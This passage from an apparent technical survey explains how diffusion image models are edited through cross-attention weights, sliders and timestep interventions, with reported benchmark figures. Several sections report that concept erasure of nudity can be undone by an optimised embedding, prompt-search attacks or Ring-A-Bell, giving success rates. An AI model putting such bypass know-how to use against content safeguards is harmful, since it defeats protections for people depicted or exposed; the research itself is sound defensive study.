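The first term makes the new matrix W′ treat plain roses as the old matrix W treated blue ones. The second keeps W′ close to W. The minimum is

W′ = (λW + ΣWcᵢ*cᵢᵀ)(λI + Σcᵢcᵢᵀ)⁻¹

For a single embedding c, this simplifies to

W′ = W + (Wc* − Wc)cᵀ / (λ + ‖c‖²)

The cross-attention edit is the GAN edit with the identity matrix in place of C and a soft target instead of a strict one. It also shifts the output for any other embedding d in the same direction, by the fraction c·d / (λ + ‖c‖²) of the requested change. If "a dog" becomes "a green dog", the edit usefully carries over to "a puppy" because the embeddings are similar, but it can also carry over to "a cat" for the same reason, which is unwanted.

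TIME edits all 16 cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The edited matrices contain 2.2% of the denoiser's parameters, and calculating the edit takes about 0.4 seconds. To test the method, Orgad and colleagues wrote 147 edits, each with five related prompts whose images should change and five neighbouring prompts whose images should not. They kept the 104 edits that the unedited model could draw well, generated 24 images per prompt and used CLIP to judge whether each image matched the source or the destination.

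On the edited prompts, the share of images with the new attribute rose from 10.5% to 88.1%, and on related prompts from 12.3% to 69.0%. On neighbouring prompts, the share that kept the old attribute fell substantially, from 90.1% to 68.3%. The CLIP score on ordinary captions fell only slightly, from 31.24 to 30.88. A larger λ protects neighbouring prompts but also makes the edit spread less to related ones. In one example, paintings of cows and photographs of goats both ended up on a beach when λ was small.

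### A list of concepts to preserve

The λ term protects all directions in the embedding space equally. In *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) protect named concepts instead. Their method, UCE, takes a set E of concepts to edit, each with a target output vᵢ*, and a set P of concepts to preserve. With W₀ as the old matrix, it minimises

Σ over E of ‖Wcᵢ − vᵢ*‖² + Σ over P of ‖Wcⱼ − W₀cⱼ‖²

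Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives

Σ(Wcᵢ − vᵢ*)cᵢᵀ + Σ(Wcⱼ − W₀cⱼ)cⱼᵀ = 0

Moving the terms that contain W to one side gives WA = B, where

A = Σcᵢcᵢᵀ + Σcⱼcⱼᵀ
B = Σvᵢ*cᵢᵀ + W₀Σcⱼcⱼᵀ

and the solution is W = BA⁻¹. The inverse exists only if the listed embeddings together span the whole embedding space. For that, the two lists would need at least as many independent concepts as the space has dimensions, so UCE adds one artificial preserve term for each coordinate axis. With these terms alone, scaled by λ, the formula turns back into TIME. With a very long preserve list, it becomes the update of MEMIT, a method for editing facts in language models, and the sum over P plays the part of C in the GAN edit.

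Take a two-dimensional example, leaving out the artificial terms. Let W₀ be the identity, so that every concept initially maps to itself. The edit should send (1, 0) to (0, 1) and preserve (0.6, 0.8). Then

- A has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64)
- B has rows (0.36, 0.48) and (1.48, 0.64)
- A⁻¹ has rows (1, −0.75) and (−0.75, 2.125)

and W = BA⁻¹ has rows (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25). It sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) and leaves (0.6, 0.8) where it was, so both conditions hold exactly.

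A concept on neither list can still move. The new matrix sends (0.8, 0.6) to (0.45, 0.95), a shift of (−0.35, 0.35), which is 35% of the edited concept's shift. Without the preserve term, TIME with a very small λ would have shifted it by 80%, so protecting one concept also reduced the change to its neighbour. But the preserve term also makes UCE send (0, 1) to (0.75, 0.25), whereas TIME would have left it unchanged. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, which leaves more room to satisfy all the conditions. The artificial terms also limit such side effects, but they turn exact conditions into approximate ones. Adding them to the example with a weight of 0.1 makes the edit go only 87% of the way and the preserved concept drift by 7% of the full shift.

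### Erasing and rebalancing with UCE

The target output determines what the edit does. To erase an artist's style, UCE maps the artist's name to the output for "art". To moderate nudity, it maps "nudity" to the output for an empty prompt.

For objects, Gandikota and colleagues ran nearly the same test as the neuron-erasure studies. After erasure with UCE, ResNet-50 recognised the target in 2.6% of images on average, down from 78.2%. It recognised the other classes in 79.8% of images, slightly above the unedited model's 78.2%, although UCE was given no list of concepts to preserve. CAD-Erase, which zeroes weights, erased objects about as well (1.8%) but lowered recognition of the other classes to 71.2%. With ESD-u, the variant of ESD that fine-tunes everything except cross-attention, the target was still recognised in 12.6% of images, and recognition of the other classes fell to 63.2%. UCE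 was weakest on garbage trucks and churches, which were still recognised in 14.8% and 8.4% of images.

Erasing many styles at once showed how much the matrices can absorb. From a list of 1,000 artists, Gandikota and colleagues erased some and preserved the rest, then generated images for ordinary captions:

| Artists erased | CLIP score | FID | LPIPS from the unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.32 | 14.49 | – |
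| 1 | 31.35 | 14.37 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 31.22 | 15.10 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 30.08 | 15.09 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 16.79 | 85.48 | 0.47 |

With up to 100 artists erased, the images remained good but differed increasingly from the unedited model's. At 500, general quality collapsed. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that a model needs a critical mass of artists, but the preserve list also shrank as the erase list grew, and was empty at 1,000 erasures. In another test, they erased ten artists and varied the number preserved. The styles of artists on neither list stayed close to the originals only when at least 500 artists were preserved.

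UCE can also change how often an attribute appears. Only 6% of Stable Diffusion's images for the prompt "CEO" showed women. UCE adds multiples of the embeddings for "male" and "female" to the profession's embedding and computes the target from the result. No formula gives the right multiples, because the proportion of women in the images doesn't depend linearly on the attention values. So the method generates test images, classifies them with CLIP, adjusts the multiples in proportion to the remaining gap from the desired ratio, and solves for W again. Once a profession is within five percentage points of that ratio, the method adds it to the preserve list so that later edits don't change it.

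The metric was the distance from an even gender split, where 0 is even and 1 is a single gender. Over 35 professions, the average fell from 0.67 to 0.22, or a split of about 61 to 39. TIME reached 0.44, or 0.31 with UCE's preserve term added. Some professions that had been nearly balanced got worse, such as counsellors, who went from 0.06 to 0.40. Gandikota and colleagues also found that words in a prompt can combine to increase the imbalance. The unedited model drew men in 50% of images for "person" but in 88% for "successful person", so balancing one word does not guarantee balance in a longer prompt.

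### The old output is still within reach

In the two-dimensional example, the edited matrix no longer returns (1, 0) for the input (1, 0), but it does return (1, 0) for the input (−0.33, 1.33). The edit changed which input produces that output without removing the output itself.

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, used this weakness to improve UCE. Their method, RECE, erases a concept c with UCE and then looks for the embedding c′ that makes the edited matrices behave most like the original ones did for c:

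minimise Σ‖Wnew c′ − Wold c‖² + λ‖c′‖²

The sum runs over the key and value matrices of all the cross-attention layers. One embedding can't satisfy all of them exactly, but this is again a least-squares problem with a formula for its solution:

c′ = (λI + ΣWnewᵀWnew)⁻¹(ΣWnewᵀWold)c

Gong and colleagues gave this c′, in place of a prompt, to a model that had been edited to erase nudity, and it generated nude people again. RECE erases c′ as well, computes the next such embedding and repeats. The λ term keeps c′ short, because erasing a long vector changes the matrices more and harms other concepts. In a trial of five rounds, the embeddings found in the first three still produced nudity and the later ones did not, so the method stops after three. RECE takes 3.4 seconds in total, compared with 1.2 seconds for UCE.

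On the I2P prompts, UCE reduced the number of exposed body parts from 646 to 186, and RECE reduced it to 66. RECE changed the images for ordinary captions slightly more, with an FID of 2.82 from the unedited model's images, compared with 1.82 for UCE. Three rounds evidently don't block all the other addresses, since attacks that use the model's weights to search for prompts still succeeded in about 65% of attempts, down from about 80% for UCE. The success rate of Ring-A-Bell, an attack that doesn't need the weights, fell from 33.1% to 13.4%.

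The effect of such an edit also depends on what the model draws for the chosen word. Given the prompt "nudity", Stable Diffusion produced images with 89 female body parts and 1 male one. After UCE erased the word, detections on I2P fell from 204 to 37 for female nudity but only from 56 to 27 for male nudity. RECE reduced detections to 8 for female nudity and 10 for male nudity.

### Larger models and sparse edits

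Novello and Tonello (2026) report in *Empty SPACE* that closed-form edits work much less well on SDXL than on Stable Diffusion 1.5. After UCE was used to erase Van Gogh from SDXL, CLIP still assigned 86% of the images for Van Gogh prompts to his style, compared with 100% before. Novello and Tonello suspect that UCE spreads tiny changes across all of SDXL's key and value matrices, which have about 340 million parameters, compared with 19 million in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

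SPACE adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of all the weights to UCE's objective. This penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, but it also rules out a one-step solution. SPACE instead repeats two operations: it takes a gradient step on UCE's objective, computed from a formula, and then moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. If that amount is 0.01, a weight of 0.034 becomes 0.024 and a weight of 0.006 becomes 0. A thousand repetitions take under two minutes because none of them runs the denoiser. At the end, 80–90% of the key and value weights are zero, and storing these weights takes 188 MB instead of 630 MB.

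SPACE reduced the share of images in Van Gogh's style to 72%. When Novello and Tonello ran the same number of iterations without the sparsity penalty, the style stayed, so the improvement comes from the sparsity, not the repetition. On SDXL, SPACE reduced the number of I2P images with nudity from 61 to 16, while UCE reduced it to 37 and RECE to 23.

Erasing only Van Gogh's style, however, also reduced recognition of Picasso's from 100% to 58%, a larger drop than for Van Gogh's own, and of Warhol's from 98% to 74%. The penalty probably contributes to this, since it applies to the weights themselves rather than to their changes, and so removes weights that other styles use. Tests on Juggernaut-XL, a model derived from SDXL, showed a similar trade-off. A stronger penalty removed more nudity but moved images for harmless prompts further from the originals.

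### Changing one image without changing the weights

Cross-attention also allows edits that leave the model's weights unchanged. Changing one word of a prompt usually changes the whole picture, even with the same starting noise. In *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) prevent this by generating two images side by side from the same noise, one from the original prompt and one from the new one. At each step, they copy the attention maps from the first run into the second. The maps determine which words affect which image positions, while the attention values still come from the new prompt. When "lemon cake" becomes "pumpkin cake", the cake keeps its shape and position but is made of pumpkin.

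Copying the maps at every step can be too restrictive. When Hertz and colleagues changed "bicycle" to "car" and copied the maps throughout, the picture still showed a bicycle. They fixed this by copying the maps only in the early steps, while t is high, and using the new prompt's own maps afterwards. This works because the early steps settle the layout. If the new prompt adds words, the method copies the maps only for the words that both prompts share. Multiplying a single word's map by a number between −2 and 2 weakens or strengthens that word's effect, for example to put more snow on a mountain. The evidence consists of example images.

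Prompt-to-Prompt and TIME can both produce blue roses. Prompt-to-Prompt needs the word "blue" in the new prompt and the attention maps of one image, and the model still produces red roses for the next user. TIME edits the weights, which changes the response to "roses" for everyone. It doesn't preserve an image's layout, because it changes the attention keys as well as the values, and changing the keys changes the attention maps. Prompt-to-Prompt can also be applied to only some of the steps, while a weight edit applies to all of them.

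### One text embedding for the whole run

Applying a weight edit to the whole run causes fewer problems in cross-attention than elsewhere in the U-Net. A GAN rule about towers starts from the features at a tower's top. A convolutional layer in a U-Net has such features too, but they change as the noise decreases, so the same rule might need a different key k* and different statistics C at each noise level. Text embeddings stay the same throughout, because the text encoder runs once and every step uses its output. Orgad and colleagues chose the key and value matrices for this reason. If the new matrix maps "roses" to the attention value for blue roses, it does so at all 50 steps, so the later steps can't bring back the red from the prompt.

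However, the formula guarantees only the attention keys and values. The attention weights also depend on each image position's query, which is computed from the current noisy image. The rest of the U-Net then processes the attention output differently depending on the timestep, so the same attention value could affect the layout at one step and the texture at another. An exact solution for W therefore does not guarantee the intended change in the image.

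The edits also leave most of the network unchanged, including the convolutions, skip connections, self-attention layers and the matrices that produce the queries. These parts can presumably still denoise a church, so erasing the word "church" should make little difference if someone adds moderate noise to a photograph of a church and denoises it with an empty prompt. Experiments so far don't show clearly how much the unedited parts matter for generation from text. In tests by Gandikota and colleagues, ESD-u, which trains the other layers, reduced nudity by 64%, compared with 49% for UCE. But in tests by Gong and colleagues, RECE, which changes only cross-attention, left fewer exposed body parts than ESD-u (66 compared with 121).

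A text embedding also cannot represent every context that a GAN rule can use. TIME could turn "a horse" into "a horse wearing a hat", but the edit might miss a horse that appears because the prompt mentions a cavalry charge. The rule that links windows to reflections would be even harder to rewrite, since an image of a kitchen can contain both when the prompt mentions neither. To reverse that rule, a researcher would have to edit the layers that process the image, where the features change from one denoising step to the next.

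## How do concept sliders turn an attribute into a weight direction?

Edits such as TIME replace one association with another, but attributes such as age, or the amount of rust on a car, come in degrees. A GAN user could set the degree by how far they moved along a direction in the latent space. *Concept Sliders* (Gandikota, Materzyńska et al., 2023) introduced a similar control for diffusion models. A concept slider is a small weight change trained for one attribute. The user can add it to the model at any strength, including a negative one.

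### A weight change with an adjustable scale

Sliders rely on low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed to fine-tune large language models cheaply. The original weight matrix W₀, of size d × k, stays frozen. Training adjusts only two thin matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × k), and their product is the weight change:

W = W₀ + α · BA

The rank r is small. A 1,280 × 1,280 matrix has about 1.6 million weights, but at rank 4, A and B together have only 10,240. B starts at zero, so the model behaves as before until training begins. For the language model GPT-3, Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough, even though the full rank was 12,288.

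The user of a slider sets α in the layer's weight matrix, W₀ + αBA. At rank one, A maps the layer's input to a single number, and B multiplies a fixed vector by that number. Suppose W₀ is the identity, A is (1, 0) and B is the column (0, 1). The input (2, 1) then gives (2, 1 + 2α), which is (2, 2) at α = 0.5 and (2, 0) at α = −0.5. The input (0, 1) gives (0, 1) for every α, because A maps it to zero. A direction in a GAN's latent space adds the same vector to every image's z, whereas the slider's effect depends on the features in the layer's input, which change from one denoising step to the next. Doubling α doubles the change in one layer's output for a given input, but not necessarily the change in the picture.

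### Deriving the training target

Gandikota and his co-workers start from the images they want the slider to favour. Take a target concept c ("person"), a positive prompt c₊ ("old person") and a negative prompt c₋ ("young person"). The new probability of an image x should be

P*(x|c) ∝ P(x|c) · [P(c₊|x) / P(c₋|x)]^η

Images that look more old than young become more likely, and η sets by how much. Bayes' rule replaces P(c₊|x) with P(x|c₊)P(c₊)/P(x), and does the same for c₋. P(x) cancels in the ratio, and P(c₊) and P(c₋) do not depend on x. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient with respect to x leaves

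∇log P*(x|c) = ∇log P(x|c) + η[∇log P(x|c₊) − ∇log P(x|c₋)]

For a noisy image, the predicted noise is proportional to such a gradient, and the factor is the same for every prompt at a given timestep. It therefore drops out:

ε̂*(c) = ε̂(c) + η[ε̂(c₊) − ε̂(c₋)]

This resembles classifier-free guidance, but it uses the difference between two opposite prompts instead of between a prompt and an empty one. If the predicted noise for a pixel is −0.5 for "person", −0.2 for "old person" and −0.6 for "young person", the target at η = 1 is −0.5 + 0.4 = −0.1. The derivation treats each noise level separately, so a full run doesn't necessarily sample from exactly P*.

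Each training step partly denoises random noise with the prompt "person", so training needs no photographs. The frozen model then makes the three predictions, and gradient descent adjusts A and B until the model with the slider predicts ε̂* from the prompt "person" alone.

A single pair of prompts can bring in other attributes. If the model draws more men for "old person" than for "young person", the difference between the predictions also points towards men. The remedy is a list of attributes to hold fixed, such as the names of ethnic groups when the slider controls age. Each listed attribute p goes into both prompts:

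ε̂*(c) = ε̂(c) + η Σ [ε̂(c₊, p) − ε̂(c₋, p)]

The prompts "old Asian person" and "young Asian person" include the same ethnicity, so the difference between them should contain little information about ethnicity. This method protects only the attributes someone has thought to list, as was also the case when Haas and colleagues removed named attributes from their eyeglasses direction.

### How strong and how selective are the edits?

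To evaluate sliders, Gandikota and colleagues generated 2,500 edited images per attribute. They measured the strength of each edit by the change in CLIP score for a text describing the edit, and used LPIPS to measure how much the image differed from the original. They compared sliders with Prompt-to-Prompt and with a method they called composition, which starts with the ordinary prompt and later adds the prediction for a second one, such as "old person".

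| Attribute | Prompt-to-Prompt: strength | LPIPS | Composition: strength | LPIPS | Slider: strength | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.10 | 0.15 | 3.14 | 0.13 | 3.93 | 0.06 |
| Hair | 3.45 | 0.15 | 5.14 | 0.15 | 5.59 | 0.10 |
| Sky | 0.43 | 0.15 | 1.55 | 0.14 | 1.56 | 0.13 |
| Rust | 7.67 | 0.25 | 6.67 | 0.18 | 7.60 | 0.09 |

The sliders changed the rest of the picture least in all four cases, but were clearly stronger only for age and hair. *FreeSliders* (Ezra, Zisling and colleagues, 2025) shows a weakness in the strength measure, which can score a slider that jumps abruptly and then stays flat higher than one that changes the image smoothly.

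Gandikota and colleagues also counted how often editing age changed a person's apparent gender or race. The slider scored 0.10 (presumably 10% of images), Prompt-to-Prompt scored 0.33 and composition scored 0.38. Without the list of attributes to hold fixed, the slider scored 0.36, so its advantage on this measure comes almost entirely from the list, which the other two methods did not have.

Removing the low-rank constraint raised the same score to 0.19 and LPIPS from 0.06 to 0.23, and lowered the strength to 3.18. The constraint apparently helps by leaving training fewer ways to change anything besides the target attribute, although this test covered only age.

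Some sliders work better in one direction than the other. A glasses slider had a much smaller range on the negative side, perhaps because it can't remove glasses from a face that has none. Sliders for attributes with a natural opposite, such as expensive and cheap, changed the CLIP score about equally in both directions.

Other sliders corrected flaws. Raters saw distorted hands in 62% of 150 images from SDXL, and in 22% of 150 images made with a "fix hands" slider from the same prompts and starting noise. In another study, raters judged images made with a general "repair" slider more realistic in 80% of comparisons, but FID improved when the slider moved in the opposite direction.

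Each slider is a separate term in the sum, so a user can add several, each with its own α. Gandikota and colleagues combined up to 50 in one image without an obvious loss of quality, but they support this only with examples.

### Training on pairs of pictures

Some changes are hard to put into words, such as a particular eyebrow shape. For these, the training data are pairs of images, A before the change and B after it. The slider at negative strength must denoise A, and at positive strength B:

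‖ε̂₋(xₜᴬ) − ε‖² + ‖ε̂₊(xₜᴮ) − ε‖²

Training the slider with opposite signs on images A and B keeps it from simply learning the people in them. Suppose a weight change at positive strength helps the model draw a face that appears in both images. At negative strength, the change has roughly the reverse effect, so the lower loss on B is offset by a higher loss on A. A weight change can reduce both loss terms only by capturing a difference between A and B.

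In a test on eye size, the training pairs enlarged the eye area by 184%, and the slider enlarged it by 175% with an LPIPS of 0.06. Of two methods that learn a concept from unpaired examples, Custom Diffusion, which fine-tunes cross-attention, enlarged the eye area by 97%, and Textual Inversion, which learns a new token, enlarged it by 81%. Both had an LPIPS above 0.2 and often added traits of the training faces, such as blonde hair or blue eyes.

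### From a GAN unit to a diffusion slider

The pairs can also come from a GAN. In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) examined the numbers that each scale one channel in StyleGAN2. They calculated how a small change in each number would affect every pixel, then compared the most affected pixels with the regions found by a segmentation network. Like dissection, the method labels units, but by their effect on the picture rather than by their activity.

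In a face model, 1,871 of the 6,048 numbers that scale feature maps each consistently affected a single region, most often clothes or hair. Some were so specific that separate numbers controlled whether an ear was visible, its shape and whether it had an earring.

Gandikota and colleagues used this method on StyleGAN3, a successor, and picked three units. Unit 77 changed the cheekbones, unit 646 the width of the left side of the face, and unit 847 the distance between the eyes. They turned each unit down and up to make before and after pictures, then used the image-pair loss to train a slider for Stable Diffusion from these pictures. In the examples, the sliders had the same kind of effect on the diffusion model's faces. The paper gives no measurements for the transfer, such as the distance between the eyes at each strength or the amount of unwanted change.

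The slider reproduces the visual effect of the GAN's unit 847. Its loss contains images and noise but none of the GAN's activations or weights, so an artist's drawings of the same change could have served as well. One number moves the eyes apart in the GAN, while the slider does it through weight changes spread over many layers of the diffusion model, where no channel need correspond to unit 847. The slider also learns anything else that unit 847 consistently changes in the image pairs.

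Dalva, Yesiltepe and Yanardag (2024), in *Learn Once, Edit Anywhere*, obtained similar controls without changing any weights. From about 1,000 pairs, most of them made with StyleGAN2, they learned a vector d that takes the place of a text embedding. At each step, the sampler adds

λ[ε̂(d) − ε̂(∅)]

to the guided prediction, and λ sets the strength. Since GeoNaviDiff used the bottleneck, GAN controls can enter a diffusion model through its weights, its text input or its deepest activations.

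### Why the slider starts late

The early steps settle the layout, so a slider that is on from the start can produce a different picture. Gandikota and colleagues therefore set α to zero for the first steps and switch the slider on later.

With α fixed, a later start preserved more of the original image but changed the attribute less. Starting between t = 850 and t = 750, on a scale where generation begins at 1,000, gave the best balance. Raising α recovers some of the edit's strength, and a late start allows larger values of α before the image loses coherence. A higher α may not help with attributes that require a new layout. A slider for cluttered rooms, for example, changed images more than most sliders did.

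A measurement in *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota and Bau, 2025) explains the timing. It compares the predicted clean image at each step with the finished image. SDXL needed about 30% of its steps to establish the structure, while distilled versions, which other researchers had trained to generate images in a few steps, established it in the first step. Skipping even one step when applying a slider to a four-step model therefore makes a large difference. The measurement doesn't show when particular attributes become fixed, and starting the slider late can hide this because the slider never acts on the steps it skips.

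### Finding sliders without naming them

A text slider requires someone to name the attribute. Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliderSpace*, instead look for the main ways in which a model's images for one prompt vary. They generate about 5,000 images for a prompt such as "picture of a monster", turn the predicted clean images into CLIP vectors and find the principal components. For each component vᵢ they train a LoRA, by default of rank one, to minimise

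1 − cos(Δφᵢ, vᵢ)

where Δφᵢ is the change that the slider makes to the CLIP vector. Since principal components are at right angles, the sliders should have distinct effects. Finding 64 of them took under two hours on one graphics card with a four-step version of SDXL.

A test on artistic styles measured how well sliders could match the variety of images made with the names of 4,388 artists. Ten automatically discovered sliders scored as well on FID as 64 concept sliders trained from prompts that a language model wrote. Sliders discovered for "person" also had recognisable effects on dogs.

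SliderSpace's directions depend on CLIP as well as on the diffusion model. When the researchers compared the predicted images directly instead of their CLIP vectors, the sliders changed colours and shapes rather than meaning. SliderSpace finds the principal components of variation in the pictures, then trains weights to reproduce that variation. Haas and colleagues instead found principal components of variation inside the denoiser, at its bottleneck. People or a language model still have to name SliderSpace's directions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's labels were not always accurate.

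### Sliders without training

Ezra and colleagues remove the LoRA. Their method, FreeSliders, uses only the neutral prompt for the first 15 of 50 steps. At each later step, it runs the frozen model with the neutral, positive and negative prompts and puts the results into the formula for ε̂*. Since it needs no access to particular layers, it also works with models for video and audio.

On ten image attributes, FreeSliders covered a slightly wider range than concept sliders (2.85 against 2.54 on a CLIP-based measure, with large variation) and changed the rest of the picture much less (an LPIPS of 0.018 against 0.062). Part of the second difference may arise because the concept sliders started earlier, at t = 800, while FreeSliders started at step 15 of 50, which is near t = 700 if the steps are evenly spaced. The target that Ezra and colleagues give for their concept sliders also doesn't list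 any attributes to hold fixed, and their benchmark doesn't count changes of gender or race.

Generation took 9.5 seconds with FreeSliders and 6.5 seconds with a trained slider, which first needed 22 minutes of training. Including training, the trained slider takes less total time after about 440 generations.

With both methods, the user has to guess the useful range of strengths. Ezra and colleagues tested values up to 16 and compared the gain in CLIP score with the change in LPIPS. For a smile, they put the limit at 8, well outside the usual range of −3 to 3. They then spaced the settings so that each step produced a similar change. This improved the overall scores of both methods but took 31 minutes per attribute, longer than training a slider.

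Other work keeps the LoRA and extends its uses. *Text Slider* (2025) covers video, and *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) trains a direction that turns the lights in a scene on or off.

### Steering compared with ablation

When Bau and colleagues switched off tree units in a GAN, they tested parts that the network already used to draw trees. A slider instead adds weights trained by gradient descent to produce the desired effect. If it makes a face look older, that shows that some weight change can alter age, but it doesn't show that the model normally sets age through the same weights.

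Training a text slider stores a difference between the frozen model's own predictions in whichever layers training may change. The model must already respond to "old" and "young", but the slider doesn't show how, and FreeSliders steers the same attributes without any weight direction. A slider trained on pictures is even weaker evidence about the original model, since training may add something new to it, as Cones did with a particular cat.

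An ablation could connect the two kinds of evidence. The columns of B show which channels an age slider changes most. Switching those channels off in the original model would test whether the model uses them to draw signs of age without the slider. Switching off the same number of random channels would provide a comparison.

Sliders provide some evidence about the features they depend on. Gandikota and Bau applied sliders trained on SDXL to four distilled versions without retraining. The age slider raised the CLIP score by 20.4% in the original model and by 17.8% to 27.1% in the distilled ones. The smile slider raised it by 19.7% in the original and by 14.0% to 33.5% in the distilled models. Distillation had changed the weights, yet the same weight update BA had a similar effect, so the features it depends on must have largely survived.

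## Does a unit mean the same thing at every timestep?

A slider trained on SDXL still works in a model that generates in four steps, so some features keep their meaning across versions of a model, but they may not keep it across timesteps. Researchers have varied when they intervene on prompts, text directions and attention heads, and found that an intervention can change the picture early in a run and do almost nothing later. Nobody appears to have tested this for single channels, and even if a channel's effect did vary over time, its meaning might stay the same.

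### One set of weights for every noise level

The denoiser receives t because the same input calls for different answers at different noise levels. Imagine "pictures" of a single pixel, which is −1 or +1 with equal probability. If the mixing equation gives the clean pixel the weight a (the √ᾱₜ of the earlier equations), the best guess for its value, given a noisy value x, is

x̂₀ = tanh(a · x / (1 − a²))

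Suppose x is 0.2. In heavy noise (a = 0.3), the best guess is 0.07, which barely favours +1. In light noise (a = 0.9), it is 0.74, which clearly favours +1. The network uses the same weights in both cases, so the timestep has to change what the channels compute.

In Stable Diffusion, each residual block adds a timestep-dependent number to each channel, and a later function suppresses negative values. Ignoring normalisation, a hypothetical channel value of 2 would fall to −1 and be mostly suppressed if one timestep added −3, but would rise to 3 and pass through if another added 1. The model can therefore use a channel at some noise levels and suppress it at others.

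The denoiser of Kadkhodaie and colleagues takes no timestep input, but its channels still behave differently over a sampling run because the image it receives changes from noise into a picture.

The task also changes across timesteps, because the early steps settle the layout. A channel that helps place a tree at t = 900 can't do the same at t = 100, when the tree's position is already set and perhaps only the texture of its bark is still undecided.

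### Adding time to the average causal effect

In a diffusion model, the average causal effect (ACE) also has to specify when the researcher forces the units on and off. Let U be a set of units and S a set of denoising steps. Then

ACE(U, S) = E[concept after inserting U during S] − E[concept after ablating U during S]

Both runs start from the same noise, the units are edited only at timesteps in S, and a segmentation network measures the concept in the finished image. If S contains every timestep, this is the closest equivalent of the GAN measure. Insertion needs a separate constant k for each timestep, since a channel's typical activation changes with the noise level.

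Treating each unit separately at each timestep makes the search much larger. A layer of 512 channels in a 50-step run has 512 × 50 = 25,600 pairs of one unit and one timestep. There are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from 512, but nearly 10⁷⁰ ways to choose 20 of these pairs. Even testing the pairs one at a time takes a lot of compute. An ablation at step 30 can reuse the first 29 steps of the normal run, so ablating one unit at each of the 50 steps in turn takes 50 + 49 + … + 1 = 1,275 calls to the denoiser. For all 512 units and 100 images, that is about 65 million calls. Testing insertion as well doubles the number, and classifier-free guidance doubles it again.

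Testing single steps could also miss real effects. If any one of ten early steps is enough to establish a tree, ablating the tree units at just one of them changes nothing, while ablating them at all ten removes the tree. It is better to test windows of consecutive steps, and five windows of ten steps give only 2,560 combinations of unit and window.

The measured effect of a unit can depend on the steps at which it is ablated. Suppose trees cover 12% of the picture in a set of generated churches. Ablating 20 units during the first ten steps reduces this to 2%, while ablating them during the last forty leaves it at 12%. If we assign each step the effect measured for its window, the average over the run is (10 × 10 + 40 × 0)/50 = 2 percentage points. This average makes the units look weak, although they have a strong effect in the first fifth of the run and none in the rest. Ablating them at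 every step would show the full 10-point reduction but not when it arises.

### Changing the prompt partway through

The largest measurements of timing so far come from changing the text prompt during generation. In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) start a picture with a neutral prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person", then switch at a chosen step to "a realistic photo of an old person" for the rest of the run. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, judges whether the person in the finished picture is old. The insertion success at that step is the share of successes over 100 starting noises. They discard starting noises that produce an old person from the neutral prompt alone, since these would count as successes at every step.

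They did this for about 800 combinations of concept and context on five models, including Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5. Time runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (finished image), and each concept has a crossing time, the last point at which a switch still succeeds in half of attempts. A high crossing time means the concept is fixed early.

Style, weather, season and time of day locked in first, then age and gender around the middle of the run, and later accessories such as glasses. The crossing times for accessories were 0.46 in Stable Diffusion 2.1, 0.41 in SDXL and 0.53 in Stable Diffusion 3.5. Concepts generally locked in earlier and more abruptly in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, which use a variant of diffusion called rectified flow. Some of this difference may come from the noise schedules, because each model kept its own and the same time can therefore mean different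 amounts of noise in different models.

The timing for a given concept also depended on the scene. SDXL could add a baby to a playground later than to a bus stop, and a horse in a living room had to appear unusually early. If a channel for horses exists, the steps at which it matters may therefore also depend on the rest of the scene.

Sammani and colleagues also tried the reverse switch, from the prompt with the concept to the neutral one. Removal generally stopped working much earlier than insertion, perhaps because a run that begins with "old" has already built an old face. This complicates the time-indexed ACE, which subtracts the result after ablation from the result after insertion. In a window mid-run, insertion might still add an object that ablation can no longer remove, and the ACE would be high for units that can't erase anything. The insertion and ablation results therefore need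 to be reported separately for each window.

These curves show how long the text can influence a picture, but not which channels are responsible. A feature that comes from the starting noise rather than the prompt could become fixed at quite a different time.

### Removing a concept for part of the run

Bandara, Kumari and Cheung (2026), in *Not All Steps Matter*, come closer to a time-indexed ablation. They work on the cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4, each of which has several heads, or attention calculations that run side by side. Two weight matrices turn the text embedding into a head's output, and the product of the two is a single matrix that a singular value decomposition splits into components:

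W = Σ σᵢ uᵢvᵢᵀ

Component i responds to direction uᵢ in the text embedding and writes direction vᵢ into the image features, with strength σᵢ. An existing method, Spectral Nullification, finds the 20% of components that respond most to a concept such as nudity and removes them at every timestep.

To find out when such components are active, Bandara and colleagues ran the model with and without the concept in the prompt. They recorded the difference in the attention output along each vᵢ and combined the differences into one number per step, the concept's energy. They then averaged the energy over 12 concepts in each of three groups. Half of the total energy had accumulated by step 4.2 of 30 for content such as nudity and violence, step 6.3 for objects and step 8.7 for styles. The order was the same in SDXL.

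They then limited the removal of nudity to one part of the run. The test used prompts designed to get past safety measures:

| Steps with removal | Prompts that still produce nudity (%) | CLIP score on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.76 | 31.54 |
| 0–5 | 37.85 | 31.47 |
| 5–10 | 57.64 | 31.41 |
| 10–20 | 63.18 | 31.24 |
| 20–30 | 67.43 | 31.12 |
| All | 18.54 | 30.64 |

The components and removal strength were the same in every row. Removal in the first five steps lowered the success rate by 6.4 percentage points per step, and removal in the last ten lowered it by 0.2 points per step. Removal in the late steps also did the most harm to ordinary images. This is the clearest evidence so far that the causal effect of a fixed part of the network depends on when it acts, although it covers only one concept and the parts are directions rather than channels.

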